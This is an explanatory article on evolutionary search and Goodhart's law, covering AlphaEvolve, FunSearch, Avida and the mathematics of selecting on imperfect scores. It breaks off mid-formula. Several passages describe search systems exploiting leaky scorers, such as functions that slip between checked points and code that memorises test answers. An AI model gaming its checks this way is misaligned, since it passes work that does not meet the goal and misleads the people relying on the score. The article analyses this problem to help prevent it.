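# Evolutionary search under simple success criteria: when it keeps improving a system and when it exploits the score

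## What does it mean to evolve something towards a score?

Evolutionary search is a way of designing things by copying and selection. A computer holds a set of candidate designs, makes altered copies, measures how each one performs, and builds the next set from the best performers. Engineers use the method to find designs they could not work out directly, and biologists use it to study evolution in an easier setting than a living population. The measurement, or score, is often simple, such as whether a program passed its tests or how far a robot got. It doesn't specify how to write the program or move the legs. Such searches have produced designs that surprised the people who ran them, but also designs that scored well and were useless.

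### Once round the loop

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) lists three requirements for evolution, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: replication, variation, and differences in fitness, so that some individuals leave more copies than others. None of these requires DNA, so a computer can meet all three by copying a block of data, changing parts of the copy at random, and keeping some copies in preference to others.

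One example, which Lehman and colleagues also use, is a legged robot that is supposed to walk. Suppose its body is fixed and its controller is a list of twenty numbers that set when each joint bends and how far. The search begins with a population of 100 random lists. A simulator runs each controller and records how many metres the robot covers before it falls. That distance is the score, or fitness, and the simulator and the rule for measuring distance together make up the scorer. Most random controllers make the robot fall at once, but a few make it stagger forward half a metre. The search program keeps the ten lists with the highest scores and discards the other ninety. It then makes ten copies of each survivor, changing one or two numbers in each copy by a small random amount. This gives 100 new controllers, and the loop repeats.

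Inheritance makes this more than guessing. A copy keeps eighteen or nineteen of its parent's numbers, and with them most of what the parent did right, while the search tries something new. If the program instead drew 100 new random lists every round, the best score in round fifty would depend on luck, just as it did in round one.

Selection is stronger when a smaller share of variants become parents. Keeping one controller in a hundred instead of ten makes selection much stronger and soon fills the population with near-copies of a single design. Variants traditionally come from random changes, but Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text, can also supply the changes by writing variations on an existing example. A search over computer programs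 can then try edits like those a programmer might make.

### Breeding and survival

In the robot example, a person decided what counts as doing well. Lehman and colleagues compare this with horse breeding, where the breeder pairs the fastest animals, or the smallest, hoping the offspring will share the trait. In digital evolution, a person writes the preference down once, as a fitness function, and the program applies it to every variant without further supervision.

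In nature, no breeder chooses which organisms reproduce. An organism's genes persist if it survives and reproduces, and "fitness" describes how well it did so. Some digital systems also evolve without a fitness function to rank their members. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes one of these, Tierra, a world of self-copying programs in which computer time stands in for energy and memory for material. Mutation produces new kinds of program, these compete with the existing ones for time and memory, and some of the new ones live off their neighbours.

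Avida, a platform that Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, lies somewhere between the two. Its programs compete to copy themselves, and in *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* the fittest program is the one that replicates faster under the prevailing conditions. But the experimenter can also reward programs for useful work. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* gives the example of bonus computer time for adding two numbers.

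The set-up in *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* shows how the two pressures combine. The starting organism's genome is a string of 100 instructions, each one of 26 possible kinds. The organism copies itself one instruction at a time, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. An organism that executes 2,000 instructions without finishing a copy dies. One that happens to acquire a rewarded logical operation, such as AND or NAND, gets more computer time, so it tends to copy itself faster. The experimenter chooses the rewards but does not set the replication rates, which depend on how the whole genome runs.

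A fitness function is a preference that somebody wrote down, and it may not match what that person wanted. Survival in Tierra can't be wrong in this way because nobody set a goal for the programs, though the results can still disappoint an observer who hoped for more. Avida's rewards make a mismatch possible again. An experimenter who rewards logic operations wants organisms that compute, but the population fills up with whatever copies itself fastest.

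### Four kinds of simple rule

A simple rule is a short, fixed success criterion that applies to results and doesn't specify how to achieve them. The rules in this literature fall roughly into four kinds, and the walking robot can illustrate all of them.

| Kind of rule | Version for the walking robot | How a variant gets to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Distance covered before falling | By doing better than the others |
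| Survival | Robots run and copy themselves only while they can reach a charging point | By lasting long enough to copy |
| Minimum bar | Any robot that covers one metre may reproduce | By clearing the bar; a second metre earns nothing |
| Difference | A robot should end up where no earlier robot did | By behaving unlike its predecessors |

Outcome rules differ in how much information they give. Distance puts every controller on a scale, while "win the game" and "pass all the tests" have only two values. If every variant fails under a two-valued rule, the score gives no basis for choosing one over another as a parent.

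A minimum bar removes some variants without ranking the rest, so very different designs can keep reproducing side by side. According to Hughes and colleagues, Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley made such a bar the first of four conditions they consider necessary for open-ended evolution. The other three are that evolving individuals create new ways of meeting the bar, that they themselves decide how to interact with their world, and that the encoding doesn't limit how complex they can become.

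Some rules reward designs for being different. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) presents one called novelty search, whose only objective is to keep finding new behaviour. It compares designs by what they do rather than how they are built, so two controllers with quite different numbers count as the same if both make the robot fall on the starting line. Novelty search still scores each design, but the score measures how far its behaviour is from past behaviour, not how far the robot walks.

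These kinds of criteria can also overlap. Avida combines survival with rewards for outcomes, and natural selection resembles a minimum bar because an organism can meet the requirement to reproduce in many ways.

### When the score is the goal and when it stands in for it

The goal is whatever the designer wants from the search, whether or not anyone can measure it. The score is the number the search acts on. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, write the goal as a function G(s), the true worth of each possible state s, and the available measure as a function M(s). The person in charge knows too little to act on G, so they keep the states for which M(s) is at least some threshold c. The discrepancy is M(s) − G(s).

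Suppose the designer of the robot wants it to cross a warehouse floor, and scores controllers by metres covered in a simulator. Controller A covers 8 metres in the simulator and 8 on the real floor, so its discrepancy is zero. Controller B covers 11 metres in the simulator but only 5 on the floor, a discrepancy of 6, because its gait needs more grip than concrete provides. The search is working as designed when it selects B, because it compares only the simulator distances, 11 and 8.

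Sometimes the score and the goal are the same, as when the designer wants a program that wins at chess and scores it on winning games. But the designer probably wants a program that is strong against opponents in general, and wins against one fixed opponent are only a sample of that. If the designer wants a good chess teacher, winning is a rather poor proxy for teaching well.

A proxy is a score that stands in for a goal it does not fully capture. For example, a test suite for computer code runs a program on a finite list of inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. Correct code passes, but so does a program that merely stores the expected answers for those inputs. The second program is an exploit, because it scores highly through a gap in the scorer and not by meeting the goal. Some scorers, called verifiers, check exactly whether a property holds, as when software checks every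 step of a formal proof. Even then, the property may not be the right one for the goal.

A small discrepancy may do no harm when selection is weak. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of picking a basketball team on height alone. Height correlates only loosely with ability, so a team of the very tallest candidates will probably include some who cannot play. Selection on M favours designs with a high G, but also designs with a large positive discrepancy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage this does depends on how often very large discrepancies occur.

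This trouble is usually called Goodhart's law, a name that comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to set policy using targets for the money supply, and each country tended to choose the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with incomes and inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures used as targets. That year the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Goodhart’s law* (2018), an unsigned web posting that reads as Goodhart's own account, calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist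 Marilyn Strathern, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities.

Evolutionary search can run into Goodhart's law without anybody trying to cheat. In banks and universities, a measure fails partly because people respond to the target, but a list of twenty numbers can't respond to its score. Some of the mechanisms Manheim and Garrabrant describe require an agent with its own aims, while others require only selection on an imperfect measure.

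### Improvement with no known end

Open-ended improvement is improvement that continues with no known end point, unlike a search that improves for a while and then levels off. The idea is close to "open-ended evolution", an older term from artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in computers and other artificial media. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, use the term for the ongoing production of novelty, of which the living world is the standard example, and say they reached no consensus on how best to categorise it. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) adds that researchers have not agreed on a standard way to measure it either.

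Hughes and colleagues offer the most exact definition. An observer watches a system produce a sequence of artefacts, which may be designs, programs or ways of playing a game, and tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artefact T after seeing the first t artefacts, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

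- **Novelty.** For every t and every later T there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict further on.
- **Learnability.** For every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Having seen more of the past makes a given artefact easier to predict.

A television showing random static stops being novel once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system meets the definition depends heavily on who is watching, and also on how long they watch. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) notes the dependence on the observer but adopts the definition anyway. Hughes and colleagues give an example where time matters. AdA is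 an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. A human observer sees new abilities appear for about a month of training before novelty starts to plateau, so Hughes and colleagues call AdA open-ended only over that period. In any experiment, a curve that is still rising at the end might have flattened soon after.

Neither condition involves a goal, so a system can be open-ended in this sense, producing learnable surprises forever, without getting better at anything its designer wants.

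A claim that an evolving system "keeps getting better" may refer to its score, how well it meets the goal, or its complexity. The score is easy to check because the search already computes it. Checking progress towards the goal requires evidence from outside the search loop, which for the warehouse robot means tests on a real floor. A search that moves from controller A to controller B raises its score by 3 metres but lowers the robot's real performance by the same amount.

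Complexity needs a separate measure, and it need not rise or fall with either of the other two. A self-copying program that loses unused instructions has fewer lines to copy, so, other things being equal, it replicates sooner and its fitness rises as it gets simpler. Complexity may also grow without selection favouring it. Lehman and Stanley describe a growing but controversial view in biology, which they trace to Stephen Jay Gould, Michael Lynch and others, that complex organisms arose mainly as a passive by-product of random change. On that view, strong selection can even hold complexity back by removing every departure from a design that already works well locally. Packard and colleagues summarise an earlier workshop report that listed the ongoing growth of complexity separately from the ongoing generation of adaptive novelty, but they point out that the two may turn out to be the same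 in practice.

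## How can a short rule produce designs that nobody specified?

A rule that counts metres walked specifies very little of a gait's design. The gait develops through repeated copying, because each round starts with the versions kept from earlier rounds. Biologists call this cumulative selection.

### Why it pays to keep partial gains

A lock with 20 dials, each with 10 positions, opens for only one combination. A search that guesses whole combinations at random needs 10²⁰ tries on average, or about three million years at a million tries a second.

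Now give the search a score, the number of dials in the right position. It holds one combination, turns one randomly chosen dial to another position, and keeps the change only if the score goes up. When k dials are still wrong, the chance of choosing a wrong dial is k/20 and the chance of turning it to the right position is 1/9, so the next gain takes 180/k tries on average. If every dial starts out wrong, the total is

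180 × (1/20 + 1/19 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 648 tries.

This reduction in tries depends on a score that registers partial success. If the score shows only "open" or "shut", a combination with 19 right dials looks the same as one with none, and the search again takes 10²⁰ tries. If the score counts only complete blocks of four right dials, and the search redraws one block at a time, it takes about 114,000 tries. The number of tries therefore depends on how large a step the search has to make by luck before the score changes.

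The lock is an easy case because a dial that is right stays right however the other dials are set. In most real designs the parts interact, and a change that helps now may have to be undone later. The lock's scorer must also already contain the combination in order to count the right dials. A real search can avoid this requirement when checking a design is easier than finding it. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of the pairs. The task is to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating any triangle or any loop of four lines. A short program can count the lines and look for forbidden loops without any information about what the best graph looks like.

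### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

An ordinary search for such a graph adds and removes lines and keeps the changes that raise the score. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, instead evolved short Python programs that generate the object. A language model wrote variants of the better programs, and the scorer ran each variant and rated its output. Georgiev and colleagues explain that this can help because many of the best mathematical objects, including the optimal 50-point graph, have short descriptions as code, while the countless mediocre graphs where an ordinary search gets stuck may not. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible in a certain kind of space with no three in a line, and better rules for packing items into bins.

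FunSearch could evolve only one function of 10 to 20 lines, and it used millions of samples from a small language model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, works on whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and can make do with thousands of samples. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, the user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that turns any variant into one or more scores. The starting program can be crude, with functions that just return a constant. The system then repeats these steps:

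1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from their code and scores, with instructions and any background the user wants to add, such as equations or a research paper.
3. A language model replies with edits. Each edit gives an exact passage of the parent's code and the text that should replace it.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the new program through the scorer. There may be several tests of increasing difficulty, so that weak programs drop out before the expensive ones.
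5. It stores the new program in the database with its scores.

In one illustration, the model is asked to improve a program that trains an image classifier. The model increases the number of processing blocks in the classifier from three to six and changes the training method to discourage large weights. A random change to the characters in the file would almost certainly have broken the program.

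The database is an archive whose design borrows from two older methods. One keeps the best example of each of many different kinds of design, and the other keeps several populations partly separate as they evolve. Both prevent the current best program from being the parent of every new one. Novikov and colleagues also found that scoring each program on several measures often improved the result, even when only one measure mattered. They suspect that programs that excel in different ways give the language model more varied examples.

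A version of the system without inheritance gave the model the same initial program every time. It did worse than the full system on both matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem, though this doesn't establish how much better evolution is than repeated sampling in general.

### Programs that search and programs that generalise

A call to a language model is slow and expensive, while scoring a graph takes almost no time. If each call yields one graph, the scorer sits idle for most of the run. Georgiev and colleagues avoid this with what they call search mode, in which AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a good object. Each program runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best object it finds. One call to the model can therefore produce a program that searches through millions of candidates.

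Each program receives the best object so far and tries to improve it, so gains accumulate in the object as well as in the code. Selection tends to favour programs that make large changes early in a run, when the object is poor, and programs that make fine adjustments later, when it is good. The final object may therefore come from a sequence of specialised programs, none of which could have produced it alone. The programs are often hard to interpret, but mathematicians can still study the object. The language model stays fixed throughout, unlike in systems that rewrite themselves.

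Search mode produces an object of one given size. In generalizer mode, a single program has to produce a good object for any size n, and its score is its average performance over many values of n. Georgiev and colleagues used this mode to look for the smallest possible Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in spaces with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve wrote a three-dimensional construction that worked for every tested prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The resulting sets have at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, slightly below the best earlier bound.

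A construction that scores well on a list of primes may not work for every prime. In this case, Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived a proof that it does, and another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer checked line by line. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

The researchers used AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode to look for a readable program that worked for all n. This mode worked better when they showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small n.

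### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of 16 numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, though his method needs some extra additions. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 table of 2×2 blocks, so using his method on the table and again to multiply the blocks takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

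Using one fewer multiplication matters because the entries of the table can themselves be large blocks, so the reduction repeats at every level. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns allows five levels of a 4×4 method. A method that uses 49 multiplications needs 49⁵ in total, about 282 million, while one that uses 48 needs about 255 million, a tenth fewer.

A method with r multiplications is an equation of the form

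AB = L₁(A)R₁(B)P₁ + … + Lᵣ(A)Rᵣ(B)Pᵣ,

where each L is a weighted sum of the entries of A, each R is a weighted sum of the entries of B, and each P is a table of weights that says where the product goes. Anyone who has the weights can expand the right-hand side and check whether it equals AB. Finding them is hard. Even for 3×3 matrices, nobody knows the smallest possible r.

Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve evolve a standard program that adjusts the weights step by step until the equation nearly holds. The scorer ran each variant from several random starting points on a range of matrix sizes. It rounded the weights to whole or half numbers so that an approximate solution wouldn't count as an exact one. A variant's score depended on the smallest r it reached and the fraction of starts that reached it, so the score could rise as a program became more reliable, even before it broke any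 record. In 15 mutations the program gained, among other things, random noise to help it explore and a penalty that pulled the weights towards whole and half numbers.

The evolved programs improved the best known multiplication count for 14 matrix sizes. For 4×4 matrices with complex entries, which include real numbers, they found an exact method with 48 multiplications. Strassen's method needs 49, and Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on it in this setting in 56 years. Other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they did not carry over to matrices of blocks. An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had reached 47, but only for arithmetic with the two numbers 0 and 1.

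AlphaEvolve's claim to be first is less secure, because Igor Kaporin had announced a similar 48-multiplication result in November 2024. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) acknowledge his result but cite *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) as showing that his method requires complex numbers. AlphaEvolve's method does not, because Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) found a change of coordinates that turns it into an equivalent method using only fractions, which they present in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*.

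The count has not changed since. The research group Epoch AI lists finding a method with 47 multiplications as an unsolved problem in *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*. Progress in 2026 was instead on how the number of operations grows for very large matrices. Used recursively, the 48 method takes a number of operations that grows roughly as n^2.79 for n×n matrices. OpenAI proved that any exponent above 9/4 is achievable, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm, though its constants are too large for anyone to use it. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the OpenAI preprint that followed in November, which gives 9/4 as the exact exponent.

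### Gains in Google's own systems

Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve on four engineering problems inside Google.

| Task | What the score measured | Further check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Performance in a simulator fed with past workloads | Recent workloads kept out of the search, then measurements across all data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
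| Dividing up large matrix multiplications when training the Gemini models | Running time on real chips | Half of the collected matrix shapes, kept out of the search | 23% average speed-up; Gemini's total training time fell by 1% |
| Simplifying an arithmetic circuit on Google's AI chips | Chip area and power use | Verification, and review by the chip's designers | Removed unnecessary bits, a saving that later design tools also caught |
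| Speeding up the attention step of a language model | Running time, with outputs compared against the original code on random inputs | Human experts confirmed the code for all possible inputs | 32% speed-up, and 15% for the steps around it |

The scheduling rule is short enough to examine. Let c be the share of a machine's free processors that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. Among the machines that can run the job, the evolved function prefers the one with the highest value of

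−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The sum of the last two terms is smallest, at 2, only when c and m are equal, so the function favours machines on which the job would use up both resources at the same rate. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free scores −3. One with 4 processors and 80 GB free has more room but scores −5.8, because the job would leave 72 GB of memory with only 2 processors to use it. The search was not told to balance the two resources, but programs that did so scored better in the simulator.

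The engineers also limited the harm a bad variant could do. The scheduling function only ranks machines the existing system has already judged able to run the job, so a poor function wastes capacity but can't send a job to a machine where it would fail. In the matrix task, AlphaEvolve could change how the work is divided but not the underlying calculation.

### Sixty-seven problems, including the failures

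In the original white paper, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%. Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, extended the list to 67 problems and aimed to report even brief, unsuccessful attempts. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most.

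Some of the improvements are tiny. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. Other improvements came in stages. In one problem, the goal is to make a function, combined with itself in a certain way, resemble a flat block as closely as possible, with a maximum score of 1. A quick run raised the record from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Two other researchers then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, which follow the slope of the score. Georgiev and colleagues resumed their own run, which also found gradient methods within a few hours and then reached 0.961. If they had stopped at 0.8962, they might have mistaken it for the limit of the approach.

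Several of the failures ended when a person supplied a hint. In one, the goal was to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The score is the square of the set's size, divided by n, and lower is better. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record of 2.6571 by itself. After the researchers showed it code for Singer difference sets, a known family, it reached 2.6390.

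In another case the hint gave a target size but no method. The researchers asked for small Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets, in a plane of q² points where q is a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly q log q points. The researchers then repeated the experiment but mentioned that a set could leave out about q^1.5 points. The new run immediately began producing sets of that kind and eventually matched the figure.

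The two modes gave different results on the problem of overlapping thin triangles to cover as little area as possible. For a fixed number of triangles, search mode beat a published construction by Keich within one or two hours. In generalizer mode, the programs produced worse constructions than Keich's for large numbers of triangles until his was suggested in the prompt as a starting point.

### What the rule did not supply

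These hints didn't change the measure of success, so the measure can't explain the improvement. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve "always performed much better" when the user was an expert in the problem, and that good advice in the prompt nearly always improved the result.

The language model also supplied knowledge. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's Kakeya construction matched one in the literature almost everywhere, although nobody had given it the paper containing that construction. The model may have learned the construction, or the standard ideas behind it, in training. This fits the researchers' view that AlphaEvolve excels at results already within reach of current mathematics, where the obstacle is the work of finding the right combination of known ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. So a design that nobody specified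 can still be built largely from ideas that people had already worked out.

A stronger model is not always worth its price. On one of the easier problems, Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with a stronger one that cost about 15 times as much per unit of text read and 30 times as much per unit written. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so running it many times was the most economical way to beat the published record, at a few dollars in total. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones, perhaps because the weaker model's suggestions were worse on average but more varied.

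The people who wrote the scorers also decided how much credit a near miss would get. For the touching spheres, a scorer could simply reject any arrangement in which two spheres overlap, but then almost every early attempt would fail and the search could not favor the ones that came closer. Georgiev and colleagues instead added up the depths of all the overlaps and asked AlphaEvolve to reduce the total to zero. Similarly, for a puzzle about cylinders that must all touch one another, they used a score based on the distances between cylinders, which worked faster and better than counting the cylinders that touched. They recommend continuous scores for some problems but not all.

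### Leaky scorers

Giving credit for near misses can also let the system exploit the score. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose because the scorer tested a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative and the scorer checks a thousand points, a function that dips below zero only between those points will pass. The system could also exploit unreliable answers from the cheap language models that some set-ups used for part of the work.

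The clearest case is the first problem the researchers tried, before they had thought of search mode. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scorer estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, the search eventually found a wildly irregular function for which the estimate was so wrong that the score was impossibly high. These scores were easy to recognise as false because mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411. In a problem with no proven upper limit, an exploit that raised the score only slightly could be mistaken for a new record.

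They now propose allowing only bounded step functions, which are flat on each of a fixed number of equal intervals. A computer can calculate the integrals of these functions exactly from the heights of the steps, so irregular designs no longer have an advantage. The same restriction had worked on the related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved every earlier bound they tried.

### What the successful runs had in common

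In all these successes, a program could score thousands of variants without human help. The scoring can be slow, since AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing time on a single variant if many machines share the work. An exact score, such as the one for the matrix weights, was enough to show that a design worked. When the score was only an estimate, people also checked the result by other means. Google's engineers measured the scheduling function's performance in real data centres, and experts reviewed the attention code because matching outputs on random inputs could not rule out a rare error.

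The score was also close to what the researchers wanted, since they valued fewer multiplications, a smaller set and a shorter running time in themselves. Part of this pattern comes from the choice of problems, because Novikov and colleagues deliberately kept to tasks that a program can grade and left out those that need experiments by hand. But the integration problem also supports the pattern within a single project, because the same system produced nonsense when its scorer could be fooled.

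Even the 48-multiplication method met its score more fully than its goal, because the score counted only multiplications and ignored additions and rounding errors, which also matter when multiplying matrices on a real computer. Mathematicians have since been working on both. The variant that Dumas and colleagues published in 2026 reduces the rounding error but needs 284 additions and other simple operations, while *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) describes one that needs 204.

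## Does stronger selection on an imperfect score still serve the goal?

A short search on AlphaEvolve's integration problem might have ended before finding any of the irregular functions that received misleadingly high scores, and its best score would then have been informative. So the same scorer can be good enough for weak selection but useless for strong selection, depending on how its errors are distributed.

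### The best of ten and the best of a thousand

A design's score M is the sum of its worth by the goal, G, and the discrepancy, ξ. Suppose G and ξ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The search draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest M. Because G and ξ contribute equally to the spread of M, a candidate's expected G is half its score. The best of 10 candidates scores 2.18 on average and has an expected G of 1.09. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. As n increases, the winner's score overstates its worth by more on average, but stronger selection still finds better designs.

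Now suppose one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit. An exploit has a G of 0, the average for unselected candidates, but a score that no ordinary candidate can beat. A batch of n candidates contains no exploit with probability 0.999ⁿ, and if it contains any, selection picks an exploit.

| Candidates compared | Expected G without exploits | Chance that an exploit wins | Expected G with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
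| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Expected G peaks at about 1.6, when the search compares somewhat more than 100 candidates. By 10,000 candidates, the search does no better than a random pick, even though its scores are the highest yet. Small trials will probably miss the problem, because a designer who tests the scorer on 100 candidates has a 90% chance of seeing no exploit. An exploit may also be worse than average. If its G is −5, expected G at 1,000 candidates is about −2.3.

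### Thin tails and thick tails

The exploits are an extreme case of a thick tail. A distribution's tail describes how quickly large values become rare. Under the standard normal, a value above 6 is more than a million times rarer than a value above 3. Under a power law where the chance of exceeding x shrinks as, for example, 1/x^2.5, doubling x makes exceeding it only 5.7 times rarer, however large x is.

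El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate how G changes as the search keeps a smaller share α of the candidates, assuming that ξ is independent of G. If G is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and ξ is exponentially distributed, the expected G rises at first and then stays flat. It stays flat because an exponential variable is memoryless, meaning that once it exceeds some level, its expected excess over that level does not depend on the level. A stricter cut at that stage therefore raises the survivors' ξ but leaves their distribution of G unchanged.

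With a power law, the higher the level ξ must exceed, the larger its expected excess over that level. Under the power law above and a cut at M = 10, a design with G = 1 needs a ξ of at least 9 to pass, and those that pass score 16 on average. A design with G = 0 needs a ξ of at least 10, and those that pass score 16.7 on average. The highest scores now tend to belong to the worse designs. As the cut gets stricter, the expected G of the designs that pass falls back to the average for unselected candidates. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, this happens even though the correlation between score and goal is above 0.99999 before selection.

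They also give a rough guide to when stronger selection backfires. If ρ is the correlation between score and goal among all candidates, keeping a share smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive when errors are thick-tailed. That share is about half the candidates at ρ = 0.9 and 14% at ρ = 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normally distributed errors, a score with ρ = 0.99 stays informative until the search keeps only about one candidate in 50 billion.

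The goal's tail matters too. When the goal G and the scorer's error ξ both follow power laws, the one with the thicker tail determines which designs score highest. If a few designs are far better than the rest and the scorer's errors are modest by comparison, nearly all the highest scores belong to excellent designs.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent, and sort the outcomes into four categories.

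| Outcome | What happens to G as the cut gets stricter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Rises to its maximum, and the score stays informative | Thick-tailed goal, thin-tailed discrepancy |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, though its correlation with the score fades to zero among the top scorers | Goal and discrepancy both normal |
| Weak | Stays below a level short of its maximum | Bounded goal, exponential discrepancy |
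| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Thick-tailed discrepancy that tends to be largest where the goal is lowest |

The 2024 paper uses "strong" more loosely, for any case in which score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. The power-law example above is strong in that sense, though G falls only to its average.

For the normal case, let a be the variance of G, b the variance of ξ, and c their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to rise together. For a high threshold m, Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that

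E[G | M > m] ≈ (a + c)m / (a + b + 2c).

When a = b = 1 and c = 0, this equals m/2, the halving in the first example. As long as G varies more than ξ, the fraction is positive and G rises without limit.

Their strong case combines a thick tail with dependence. G follows an exponential distribution, and the discrepancy tends to be large when G is small, as when a program that only stores the expected answers gets full marks. The expected G then falls towards zero as m rises. It falls faster, however, when the discrepancy's tail is thinner, so the tails alone don't determine the outcome once the two quantities depend on each other. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already built a case in which G falls without limit, even though the discrepancy averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of G.

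They also simulated a recommendation system with a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system has already shown. The score underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, score and goal had a 0.8 correlation, which most designers would be happy with. The best version had a true value of 56,539 on their scale of user satisfaction, while the version with the highest score, 61,099, had a true value of 986. They offer this as an illustration, not evidence about real systems.

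*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from this kind of theorem that nobody can predict when further optimisation will start to do harm, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation. The claim about the turning point fits the exploit example, where that point depends on an event so rare that small samples usually miss it. The paper also treats the strong case as the plausible default, but the theorems don't establish that, because the outcome depends on the distribution. And a designer who can measure G on some of the winners may notice when the turning point is reached, even without having predicted it.

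### Luck over many generations

A single choice leaves out inheritance. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) studies a small model that includes it. Each individual has a genotype, which is a number it passes on, and a phenotype, which is the number selection acts on. A child's genotype is its parent's plus a random mutation, and its phenotype is its own genotype plus fresh random noise. Each generation has N children, and the K with the highest phenotypes become the parents of the next N.

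The genotype corresponds to G, the phenotype to M and the noise to ξ. For the walking robot, the noise would be luck in a single trial, such as a stumble that carries it forward.

The model describes selection strength by γ = log K / log N, so K = N^γ. A small γ means few parents and strong selection. With 100,000 children, a γ of 0.8 gives 10,000 parents, 0.5 gives 316, and 0.2 gives 10.

In simulations the average genotype rises by a steady amount per generation. Making selection stronger speeds this up until γ reaches a critical value, γ_c. Beyond that, stronger selection slows it down. The critical value depends on μ, the spread of mutations divided by the spread of the noise. If k is 1/μ rounded down to a whole number, then for very large populations

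γ_c = k/(k + 1) × (1 − μ/(2 − kμ)).

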